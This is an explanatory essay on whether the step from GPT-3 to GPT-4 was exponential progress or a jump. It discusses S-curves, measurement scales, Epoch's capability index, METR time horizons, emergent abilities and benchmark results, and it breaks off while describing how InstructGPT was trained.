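# Was the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 exponential progress? Jumps, refinement and plateaus in AI capability

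## What does it mean to say that AI progress is exponential, or that it comes in jumps?

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are large language models from the American company OpenAI. A language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Its developers have it guess the next word again and again in a very large collection of text, and they adjust its internal numbers (its parameters) to improve the guesses. They do not write grammar or facts into it. A program that guesses well enough can answer questions, because the likely continuation of a question is often its answer. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Hardly anyone disputes that GPT-4 was far more capable, but people still disagree about whether it was part of a steady exponential trend or a leap with only small improvements to follow.

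### What users could do with GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that it could translate, answer trivia questions, unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic without separate training for each task. It did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension. It also worked best when the user gave it examples. To get a French translation, a user would type several English phrases with their French equivalents, then the English phrase for the model to translate. Brown and colleagues typically gave it 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into its context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about three pages.

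With GPT-4, a user could give instructions, including long and detailed ones. The standard version had a context window four times as large as GPT-3's. The model also accepted pictures. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it correctly explains why a phone with a bulky old monitor plug in its charging port is funny. But some of the changes users noticed had arrived before GPT-4. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5, the intermediate model behind the first version of ChatGPT, brought the change from showing the model a pattern to telling an assistant what to do.

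How big the difference looks depends on the request. An OpenAI web page compares successive models' answers to the same prompts. Asked for a poem about Newton's laws, a 2021 model from the GPT-3 family, more recent than the 2020 original, wrote four sentences of plain prose, while GPT-4 wrote a long rhyming poem that covered the laws one by one. Asked for a limerick about a dog, both models produced a recognisable limerick, and the gap between them is small. OpenAI picked these prompts for a page meant to highlight progress, so they illustrate the change without measuring it.

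Developers build these models in two stages. Pretraining is the learning from large amounts of text described above. Post-training then makes the model more useful, partly through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. According to OpenAI, GPT-4's ability to pass exams came mainly from pretraining, while post-training made it respond to a question by answering it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model; OpenAI did not disclose the figure for GPT-4. Developers later trained reasoning models to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computation for every answer.

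Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near the maximum, so it no longer measures improvement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, ran into this problem when it compared GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, because most of the benchmarks on which GPT-3 had achieved a meaningful score were saturated before GPT-5 came out.

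### Three claims about progress

If AI progress is exponential, some sensible measure of capability multiplies by the same factor every year. On this view, GPT-4 was a big step because it came almost three years after GPT-3, and the measure would multiply by the same amount over any other period of that length. The growth is exponential because the yearly factor is constant, so even a quantity that rises by only 2% a year is growing exponentially.

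Others expect a jump, then refinement, then a plateau. They define a jump as an advance much larger than the earlier trend would have produced in the same time, and they think one occurs when a new approach arrives. Developers then refine the approach through small improvements until progress reaches a plateau, where the measure hardly rises. On this view, GPT-4 was at or near the top of the jump and later models are refinements, much as phones changed enormously with the first smartphones and only modestly afterwards.

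According to the claim of successive S-curves, each approach levels off but the field as a whole does not, because another approach takes over. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives the airspeed record as an example ("sigmoid" is another word for S-curve). By his account, three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, each improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it.

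Such a series can look like a steady trend. Suppose that a new approach arrives every four years and that each has a ceiling ten times as high as the one before. The best available performance then rises tenfold every four years, which is equivalent to constant growth of 78% a year. Measurements taken once every four years would show a perfect exponential, while monthly measurements would show a staircase. Both descriptions fit the past, but the staircase continues only if someone keeps inventing new approaches. In Alexander's example, the speed record has stayed at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to develop a successor to the ramjet.

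### Exponential, logistic and step-shaped growth

Each claim corresponds to a shape. If a quantity starts at x₀ and has a doubling time of T years, exponential growth takes it to x₀ · 2^(t/T) after t years. Logistic growth, the standard form of the S-curve, starts in almost the same way but has a ceiling K. Its rate of increase at any moment is

dx/dt = r · x · (1 − x/K),

where r is the growth rate at the very start and the bracket is the share of the ceiling still unused. While x is small the bracket is close to 1 and the growth is nearly exponential. As x approaches K the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The curve climbs fastest at its inflection point, which lies at half the ceiling. Step-shaped growth is close to flat, rises abruptly, and is close to flat again. The numbers below are invented.

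| Year | Exponential (doubles every year) | Logistic (ceiling of 100) | Step-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 64 | 39 | 50 |
| 8 | 256 | 72 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | 58 |

In year 4 the exponential is at 16 and the logistic curve is at 14, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. By year 6 the gap is wide, but an analyst who has only the data, and doesn't know that the true starting rate was a doubling every year, can't see it. An exponential fitted to the logistic curve's yearly values from year 0 to year 6, almost its entire first half, grows about 86% a year and passes within 13% of every point. Extended to year 10, this apparently good fit predicts about 525, when the logistic curve has reached only 91. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and take a few disappointing data points on a true exponential for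 the first sign of a ceiling.

The choice of axis adds to the confusion. On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so the first few values in the exponential column lie flat along the bottom of the chart and the last one shoots upwards. Wherever the chart stops, whether at year 6 or later, it looks as if little happened for years and something dramatic has just begun. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the rise from 1 to 4 takes up as much room as the rise from 256 to 1,024. The exponential column becomes a straight line, with no point where growth seems to take off.

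On a linear axis, the logistic column seems to accelerate until between years 6 and 7. On a logarithmic axis, it bends downwards from the beginning, though at first too slightly to see. The step looks like a step on both axes. A logarithmic axis is better for finding jumps, because steady exponential growth can look like a sudden recent rise on a linear axis but not on a logarithmic one.

### Inputs, scores and usefulness

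Describing AI progress as exponential or as a series of jumps requires a quantity to plot, and people who call it exponential often switch between three. The first is inputs, such as compute, money and data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, the training compute of the most compute-intensive models had grown about fivefold a year in recent years. The second is test scores. The third is usefulness, meaning what people get done with the systems.

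Exponential growth in inputs does not guarantee exponential growth in scores. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds five points to a test score. If a company multiplies its compute by ten every two years, its compute grows exponentially, but its score rises by a steady 2.5 points a year.

A dispute from April 2024 shows how easily the two are confused. Ethan Mollick, a professor of management at the Wharton School, had written that the capabilities of language models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2024), in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, pointed out that the study behind this figure had instead measured the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, which halved roughly every eight months. Marcus was right about the distinction. Needing less compute to match last year's performance is real progress,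 but by itself it does not show how far the best performance has risen.

Many scores are percentages, and *Large language models are not improving exponentially* (2026) points out that an exponential curve fitted to a percentage will eventually pass 100%, which no model can do. The essay's conclusion that such charts are evidence of slowing improvement in AI is weaker, because the ceiling is a limit of the test, and a model may keep improving in ways the test can no longer measure. Its warning about measures of how long a task a model can complete is better supported. If developers let their models run for longer, part of the rise in these measures may reflect the extra running time, which is an input.

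A model's usefulness can lag far behind its test scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that pre-release test results do not reliably predict value in practice. For example, a model that scores 90% on a programming benchmark may not be able to build working software. Adoption also takes time. Medical systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training.

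Usefulness can rise faster than test scores. If a job has ten steps that must all go right, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the job in about 35% of attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish in about 90% of them. A nine-point gain on a test of single steps will therefore feel like a jump to users, because a tool that usually failed at the whole job now usually completes it.

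### Who argues for what, and why it matters

Mollick is among the best-known advocates of constant growth, though he once conceded in a social media post that "logistic" would be the technically correct word. On one measure, Epoch AI judged the steps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to be consistent with the same long-run exponential trend, which supports his view. But the rate may not be constant, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests steady trends against curves that speed up. Thirteen months after GPT-4 appeared, Marcus argued that progress had reached a plateau, with huge jumps to GPT-3 and GPT-4 and diminishing returns since. Alexander accepts that every exponential must flatten eventually, but denies that this is a reason to expect it now. When nobody understands the causes of a trend, his default guess is that it will last about as long again as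 it already has.

The answer matters most to people whose decisions take years to pay off, such as a government drafting a law or a company building a data centre. If capability doubles every year, the systems in use five years from now will be 32 times as capable on that measure, and rules written around today's models will be out of date before they take full effect. If a plateau is near, today's models are a fair guide to future ones, and effort is best spent learning to use them well. A planner who believes in successive S-curves would conclude little from a slow year, and would watch for new approaches more closely than for the latest benchmark results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says progress could plausibly stall, slow, continue or accelerate through 2030, and urges policymakers to plan for more than one of these outcomes. Acting too early may leave them with ineffective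 measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave them no time to act.

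## On what scale could AI progress be exponential?

Some measures of AI capability only rank models. Others also give the size of the gap between two models, but not how many times better one is than the other.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

On an ordinal scale, only the order means anything. Finishing positions in a race, for example, show that the winner beat the runner-up, but not whether it was by a tenth of a second or ten minutes.

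On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts. In degrees Celsius, for example, a rise from 10 to 20 is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero on this scale is only the freezing point of water. The same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50.

A ratio scale has equal intervals and a true zero, so multiplication makes sense as well. A 20-kilogram suitcase is twice as heavy as a 10-kilogram one, and it is still twice as heavy in pounds.

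An ordinal scale is enough to say that GPT-4 is better than GPT-3. Saying that GPT-4 was a bigger leap than GPT-5 requires an interval scale, because the claim compares two differences. "Twice as capable" and "exponential" both require a ratio scale, because they describe multiplication.

Suppose four successive models score 1, 2, 4 and 8. If the scale has a true zero, this is exponential growth. If the zero is arbitrary, a researcher could just as validly add 10 to every score and get 11, 12, 14 and 18. These scores don't grow by a constant factor, but each gain is still twice the one before, so progress is accelerating. If only the order of the scores matters, a researcher could also replace them with 1, 2, 3 and 4, which show no acceleration.

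### Benchmark percentages

Most benchmarks report the share of questions that a model answers correctly. This is a ratio scale for counting questions, since 40 right answers are twice as many as 20, but it is a much weaker measure of ability. A model that scores zero on a set of very hard problems still has some ability, and one that scores 100% may have room to improve. On a multiple-choice test with five options, guessing alone gives 20%. If some of the official answers are wrong, even a perfect model will score below 100%. The scores of steadily improving models will therefore tend to follow an S-curve, changing little near the floor and the ceiling.

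The shape of a benchmark's score curve depends partly on which questions its designers chose. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, illustrates this with FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model whose score jumps by 20 percentage points has solved 60 more problems. The score rises by the same amount whether the model has become better at mathematics in general or has gained a single skill that all 60 problems require.

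Even a well-chosen test doesn't settle how many times as good one test-taker is as another, because the ratio depends on how the scores are expressed and nothing in the test favours one way over another. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, imagines two people who score 6 out of 10 and 4 out of 10 on a maths test. The first is 1.5 times as good as the second by share of right answers, but 2.25 times as good by odds (right answers per wrong answer), which are 6:4 and 4:6.

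### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, which chess players use, come from the results of contests. If players A and B have ratings S_A and S_B, the probability that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points gives a player a 64% chance of winning, whether the opponent is a beginner or a champion. For language models, the contest can be a user choosing between two models' answers to the same prompt.

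Unlike an Elo rating, the odds of winning have a true zero. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of about 120 points means odds of 2 to 1. If a model's developers raise its rating by 120 points every year, its odds against any fixed opponent roughly double each year. The same progress can be correctly charted as a straight line in rating or an exponential in odds.

In chess, being good is nearly the same as winning, so these odds come close to a ratio scale of ability. Even so, the best chess programs never lose to a human, so the odds would make them infinitely better than any grandmaster. The problem is worse outside games. A model that beats another on coding problems 999 times in 1,000 isn't necessarily 1,000 times as good a programmer, because, as Lewis points out, a small advantage can win nearly every time if the contest is good at detecting small differences.

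### Log loss

Log loss measures how well a model predicts text. The loss on each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word before seeing it. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 10% gives 2.3, and 100% gives zero. The model's log loss is the average over a large amount of text. Perplexity is the number e (about 2.72) raised to the power of the log loss.

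Converting log loss to perplexity changes the apparent shape of progress. If log loss falls from 3 to 2 and then from 2 to 1, the two steps are equal. Over the same steps, perplexity falls from 20 to 7.4 and then to 2.7, so the first looks almost three times as large as the second.

Log loss is unusually precise and does not depend on anyone's choice of exam questions, but it is hard to translate into anything else. Lewis compares it to the size of a person's vocabulary, which is easy to count and correlates somewhat with intelligence. Going from 2,000 words to 3,000 improves someone's command of a language much more than going from 30,000 to 31,000.

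### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models that have few tests in common. It combines about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, using a method from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. The formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%.

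Take a benchmark with α = 1. A model that scores 27% has a capability one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 88% is two units above it, so the models are three units apart. Epoch AI applies this reasoning to all the benchmarks at once, using a computer to search for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. Two models can then appear on the same chart even if one was tested only on easy benchmarks and the other only on hard ones.

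The zero of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every model's capability C and every benchmark's difficulty D leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The unit is arbitrary too. Epoch AI originally gave GPT-5 a value of 2.7 and later changed the scale so that it scores 150. The index is therefore an interval scale at best, and percentage changes in it are meaningless. The best models' scores form a fairly straight line when plotted against release date, and the line has been steeper since 2024.

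The choice of σ determines which intervals count as equal. With the logistic curve, a rise from 50% to 73% counts for as much as a rise from 88% to 95%. Epoch AI also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 1, on which every percentage point between the cut-offs counts the same. According to Lewis, both versions explain 86% to 87% of the variation in the data, so we can't tell from the scores alone which intervals are right. He accepts that this choice hardly changes the overall picture. He has more doubts about a second assumption, that every benchmark follows the same curve apart from its difficulty and slope. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles and science questions should follow the same curve.

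### The time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI capability by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The measure does not count how long the model itself takes.

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections:

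- SWAA has 66 single-step tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password.
- HCAST has 97 tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. In one nine-minute task, the model has to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it has to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples.
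- RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each.

A computer program scores the answers. To find the length of each task, METR timed professionals in more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. It used the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, and its researchers estimated the length of tasks without usable timing. Each model then attempted each task about eight times.

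METR fits the following formula to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. Suppose β is 0.7 and the logarithms are to base 2, so doubling a time adds one to its logarithm. The table shows the success rates of a model with a one-hour horizon and a successor with a two-hour horizon.

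| Human time for the task | Model with a 1-hour horizon | Model with a 2-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 33% |

METR does the calculation in reverse, using known success rates and task lengths to solve for h and β. The horizon also depends heavily on the success threshold. In the example, the first model has a 50% horizon of an hour but an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

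Minutes have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that a time horizon has doubled. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of the best models had grown exponentially since 2019. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a good common measure for very different kinds of task, and takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real.

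A task's length in human minutes depends on who is timed. On some real problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. If METR had timed only faster workers, every horizon would be shorter, but the growth rate would not change if those workers were faster by the same factor on every task.

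The choice of tasks also matters. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits horizons to a collection of mathematical programming problems and interprets those horizons as summaries of success on that benchmark, not as constants that hold for a model across all tasks.

### Are the ECI and the time horizon the same picture?

On a linear axis, the ECI rises gently in a straight line, suggesting steady improvement, while METR's time horizon curves sharply upwards, suggesting explosive growth. Lewis argues that the two charts are nearly the same picture on different vertical axes, and that neither axis can be trusted as a scale of capability.

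The two formulas show why, since METR's is the ECI formula with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. The main difference is that Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, while METR bases a task's difficulty on human working time. If the capability term rises by the same amount every year, its chart is a straight line. In METR's formula that term is the logarithm of the horizon, so the horizon multiplies by the same factor every year. Lewis also compared METR's horizons with the plain share of tasks that each model completed, and found that the horizon doubled with roughly every six percentage points.

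Even if the two charts agree, the question remains whether capability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm. Lewis tests the first option on two versions of Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability directly, this 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the gain is about 1.3 doublings, compared with 13 between GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds, and Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that the example is extreme and that the estimates for such long horizons are uncertain. But every exponential has this property, because the gain over slightly more than one doubling time always exceeds all the growth before it.

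The choice of axis also affects the comparison between GPT models. Lewis calculates that, measured in minutes, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On an early version of Epoch AI's index, it was about twice as large.

Lewis suggests an explanation for the exponential that has little to do with AI, which is that the time people need for tasks grows exponentially as the tasks get harder. An adult remembers the answer to a multiplication problem in a second or so, while a child who hasn't learned the tables has to work it out. The same adult might need weeks with a textbook to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics can answer quickly. Psychologists who study response times find a similar pattern, in which differences in ability multiply the time a task takes instead of adding to it. Steady gains in a model's ability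 would then appear as exponential growth when measured in minutes.

Lewis also questions the apparent acceleration in 2024. It appears in both the ECI and the time horizon, but the two may not confirm each other, because both could reflect changes in the tests. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where such models are strongest. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 had slopes (α) about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average. In METR's suite, the trend bends when models complete about a quarter of the tasks, which is roughly where the very short SWAA tasks end and the longer HCAST tasks begin. If small improvements in capability raise scores more on the HCAST tasks, steady progress would seem to speed up at that point. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and a real acceleration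 could have produced the same pattern. Recalculating the ECI using only benchmarks that are older than the models they score could help test this explanation.

### Replies to Lewis

Many readers agreed with Lewis. In the EA Forum discussion of the essay, one commenter wrote that practically everyone who works on these measures shares his view. Another saw no conflict between the two charts, since a steady rise in an Elo-type rating is the same as exponential growth in the odds of success. That is correct, and close to what Lewis says himself, but it doesn't settle whether capability should be measured by the rating or the odds.

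The essay also appeared on the forum LessWrong, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. A commenter there pointed out that the ECI and the time horizon correlate at 0.85, which suggests that both capture something general. Lewis agreed that this helps rank models, but not measure the gaps between them. Another commenter recommended taking the logarithm of the horizon, which turns the curve into a straight line. Lewis replied that this makes the chart easier to read but doesn't show whether the horizon or its logarithm is proportional to capability.

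A third LessWrong commenter doubted that the exact shape of the curve matters for most purposes if every measure is improving. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to prepare for better AI at all, but it doesn't help with the dispute over jumps and plateaus, which is about the shape.

A commenter on the EA Forum defended measurement in general by pointing out that temperature is not simple either. Gas-expansion thermometers and those based on electrical conductivity give the same reading only where their makers force them to, and cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Scientists manage by checking whether their measurements predict the outcomes they care about. The commenter suggested doing the same with AI and asking narrower questions, such as how likely a model is to solve a problem that takes a skilled person a week.

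The best solution is to name the quantity that is growing. "The time horizon on METR's tasks has grown exponentially" is a claim about minutes, and further measurements could prove it wrong. Minutes are also the natural unit for a manager who wants to know how long a job an AI can take on. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* similarly warns against reading trends into percentages from mixed sets of questions, but is less critical of time horizons and Elo ratings. METR's data do not establish the much larger claim that "AI capability has grown exponentially."

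Lewis considers money the least bad measure, because people care about it directly. He notes that time horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers found productivity effects between −20% and +20%. But extending a trend can mislead even when the unit is good. An EA Forum commenter who liked revenue as a measure observed that if the current trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

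### Is every tenfold increase in the time horizon equally hard?

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. It replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a single flexible curve for all models, fitted to the data.

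The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. In METR's suite, a typical half-hour task is only slightly harder for an AI model than a typical two-minute task. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on a logarithmic chart.

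To test whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their statistical models to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Both versions of their method predicted better than a METR-style straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. For most individual AI models the improvement was too small to be certain of, so the evidence for the method comes from the combined results.

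The human timings may partly explain the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of people at work and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the workers often spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If this overhead varies from task to task, human time is a poor guide to difficulty in that range.

The flat stretch matters especially for GPT-4, whose time horizon was about 4 minutes, and the straight-line method fits models of that era worst. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that going from 4 minutes to 15 may be quite a small improvement in ability, even though it is almost two doublings. Part of the growth in time horizons soon after GPT-4 may therefore have been unusually easy to achieve.

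Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend in METR's chart. They calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into minutes, much as Epoch AI does. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's logarithmic axis, the results almost exactly matched METR's published values. METR's chart may therefore measure general ability on its tasks better than it measures the time horizon it is meant to show. This supports Lewis's claim that the logarithm of the horizon and an ECI-style score are much the same.

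The relation between time and difficulty could bend again for longer tasks, but there is little evidence about them. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR's 228 tasks include 31 with an estimated length of eight hours or more, and only five of those have measured human completion times.

### How a pass-or-fail test can turn smooth progress into a jump

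Users notice a jump when a tool becomes able to finish a ten-step job, and pass-or-fail tests can show the same jump. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of finishing the job is the per-step accuracy raised to the power of the number of steps, so the jump is sharper on longer tasks.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost 0% |
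| 90% | 35% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

When accuracy per step rises from 80% to 99%, success on the ten-step task rises from 11% to 90%. A tester who counted only finished tasks would see a nearly useless model become reliable, while one who gave credit for each correct step would see a gain of 19 percentage points. On the 100-step task, success stays near zero until accuracy per step passes 95%, then rises steeply.

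This effect is central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and gives dozens of examples. In one, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no arithmetic problems right, but accuracy rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. Nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models. If capabilities often appear this way, a jump like GPT-4 could come with little warning.

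Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Most arithmetic tests count an answer as wrong if a single digit is wrong. When Schaeffer and his colleagues counted how many digits the model would have to change to correct its answer, GPT-3's performance improved smoothly with size. They also gave the small models many more problems and found that their accuracy was low but not zero, which a short test could not detect. In BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only when the model rated the correct option highest. The researchers also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition systems by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

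Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual improvement, but they doubted that it explained every case. In a later essay, Wei added that exact answers are often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and a close answer like 37 is no use to them.

Both sides are right, but about different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues' result helps forecasters, because a measure that gives partial credit can reveal progress before the pass rate moves, but the jump is still real for users. Even with partial credit, the shape of progress depends on the scale used. In the ten-step example, accuracy per step rose by less than a quarter, from 80% to 99%, while the error rate fell twentyfold, from 20% to 1%.

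The time horizon reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Each of METR's tasks is pass-or-fail, but the tasks vary so much in length that models begin to pass them at different times, and the separate jumps blend into a smoother trend. A single set of similar tasks would not spread out the jumps in this way. The GPT-3 model that METR tested failed every HCAST and RE-Bench task, so any later model's success on those tasks looks like a jump from zero.

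## How large was the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and was it off the trend?

GPT-4 was released in mid-March 2023, about 33.5 months after GPT-3's release in late May 2020. Whether it was a jump depends on whether it improved on GPT-3 by more than we would expect from nearly three years of ordinary progress.

### Training compute and test scores

GPT-3's training compute follows from its size. Brown and colleagues counted one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token of training text, then multiplied by three, because learning from a guess takes about twice as much work as making it. That makes six operations per parameter per token. With 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the total is

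6 × (174.6 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ operations.

OpenAI published no such numbers for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates from the hardware and the length of the training run that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about 67 times as many as GPT-3, and labels the estimate low-precision. Over the 33.5 months between the two models, that is growth of about 4.5 times a year. The increase was large but ordinary for the period, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives fivefold yearly growth for the most compute-intensive models. If Epoch AI's estimate is off by a factor of two in either direction, the yearly growth is still between 3.5 and 5.8 times.

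The best-known test that both models took is MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPT-3 answered 43.9% correctly. Guessing gives 25%, crowd workers without special training got 34.5%, and the researchers estimated expert level at about 89.8%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. GPT-3 therefore covered 29% of the distance from guessing to expert level, and GPT-4 covered 95%.

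*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each problem describes a short Python function for the model to write. One asks for the sum of all the odd numbers in even positions in a list. A program runs the function and checks its output. GPT-3 solved none of the problems and GPT-4 solved 67%.

### The bar exam

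GPT-4's most famous result came from the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile of test-takers, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th percentile. OpenAI gave no score for GPT-3, so the result shows the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

The 90th percentile that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on the bar exam was probably too high. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) points out that OpenAI cited no source for it. The figure roughly matches a conversion table from a February sitting in Illinois, and most people who sit the exam in February failed it in July. GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile among July candidates, about the 62nd among people taking the exam for the first time, and between the 45th and 48th among those who passed. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice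 score but questioned how the essays had been graded. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first calculated the percentile reject his conclusion.

Martínez's correction reduces the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 80 percentile points to between 58 and 68, which he still calls impressive. The exact figure depends on how much lower GPT-3.5 would also rank against July's stronger candidates. It started at the 10th percentile, so it could fall by at most ten points.

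The bar exam was also an unusually favourable case. On the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, GPT-3.5 scored at the 40th percentile and GPT-4 at the 88th. On the writing part of the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, both models scored at the 54th percentile. Both were in the bottom 5% on Codeforces, a site for competitive programming. On one school mathematics contest, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150, below GPT-3.5's 36.

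### The models between GPT-3 and GPT-4

The scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4 alone cannot show the shape of the curve, because a straight line, an exponential, an S-curve and a step can all pass through two points. OpenAI also released several models between the two, and much of the apparent leap came from those models. Some people have concluded that progress slowed down, because GPT-4 took longer to arrive than GPT-3, which followed GPT-2 by little more than a year, but that comparison leaves out the models in between.

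For Codex, released in July 2021, Chen and colleagues further trained GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of public Python code. The largest solved 28.8% of HumanEval, and a version with extra training on correct, self-contained functions solved 37.7%. Both were about a fifteenth of GPT-3's size. GPT-J, an even smaller model from other developers, was trained on more code than GPT-3 and solved 11.4%. GPT-3 therefore scored zero mostly because of what OpenAI had trained it on.

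In 2021, Codex could already solve most HumanEval problems if it had enough attempts. When Chen and colleagues let it try each problem 100 times, at least one program was correct for 70.2% of the problems, though a user would have had to pick it out from dozens of wrong ones. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 67% on the first try.

InstructGPT, from early 2022, changed how the model responded to users. It had the same architecture as GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI made it in three steps:

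1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model learned to predict their rankings.
3. The first model practised on further prompts, with the second model's predictions as its reward.

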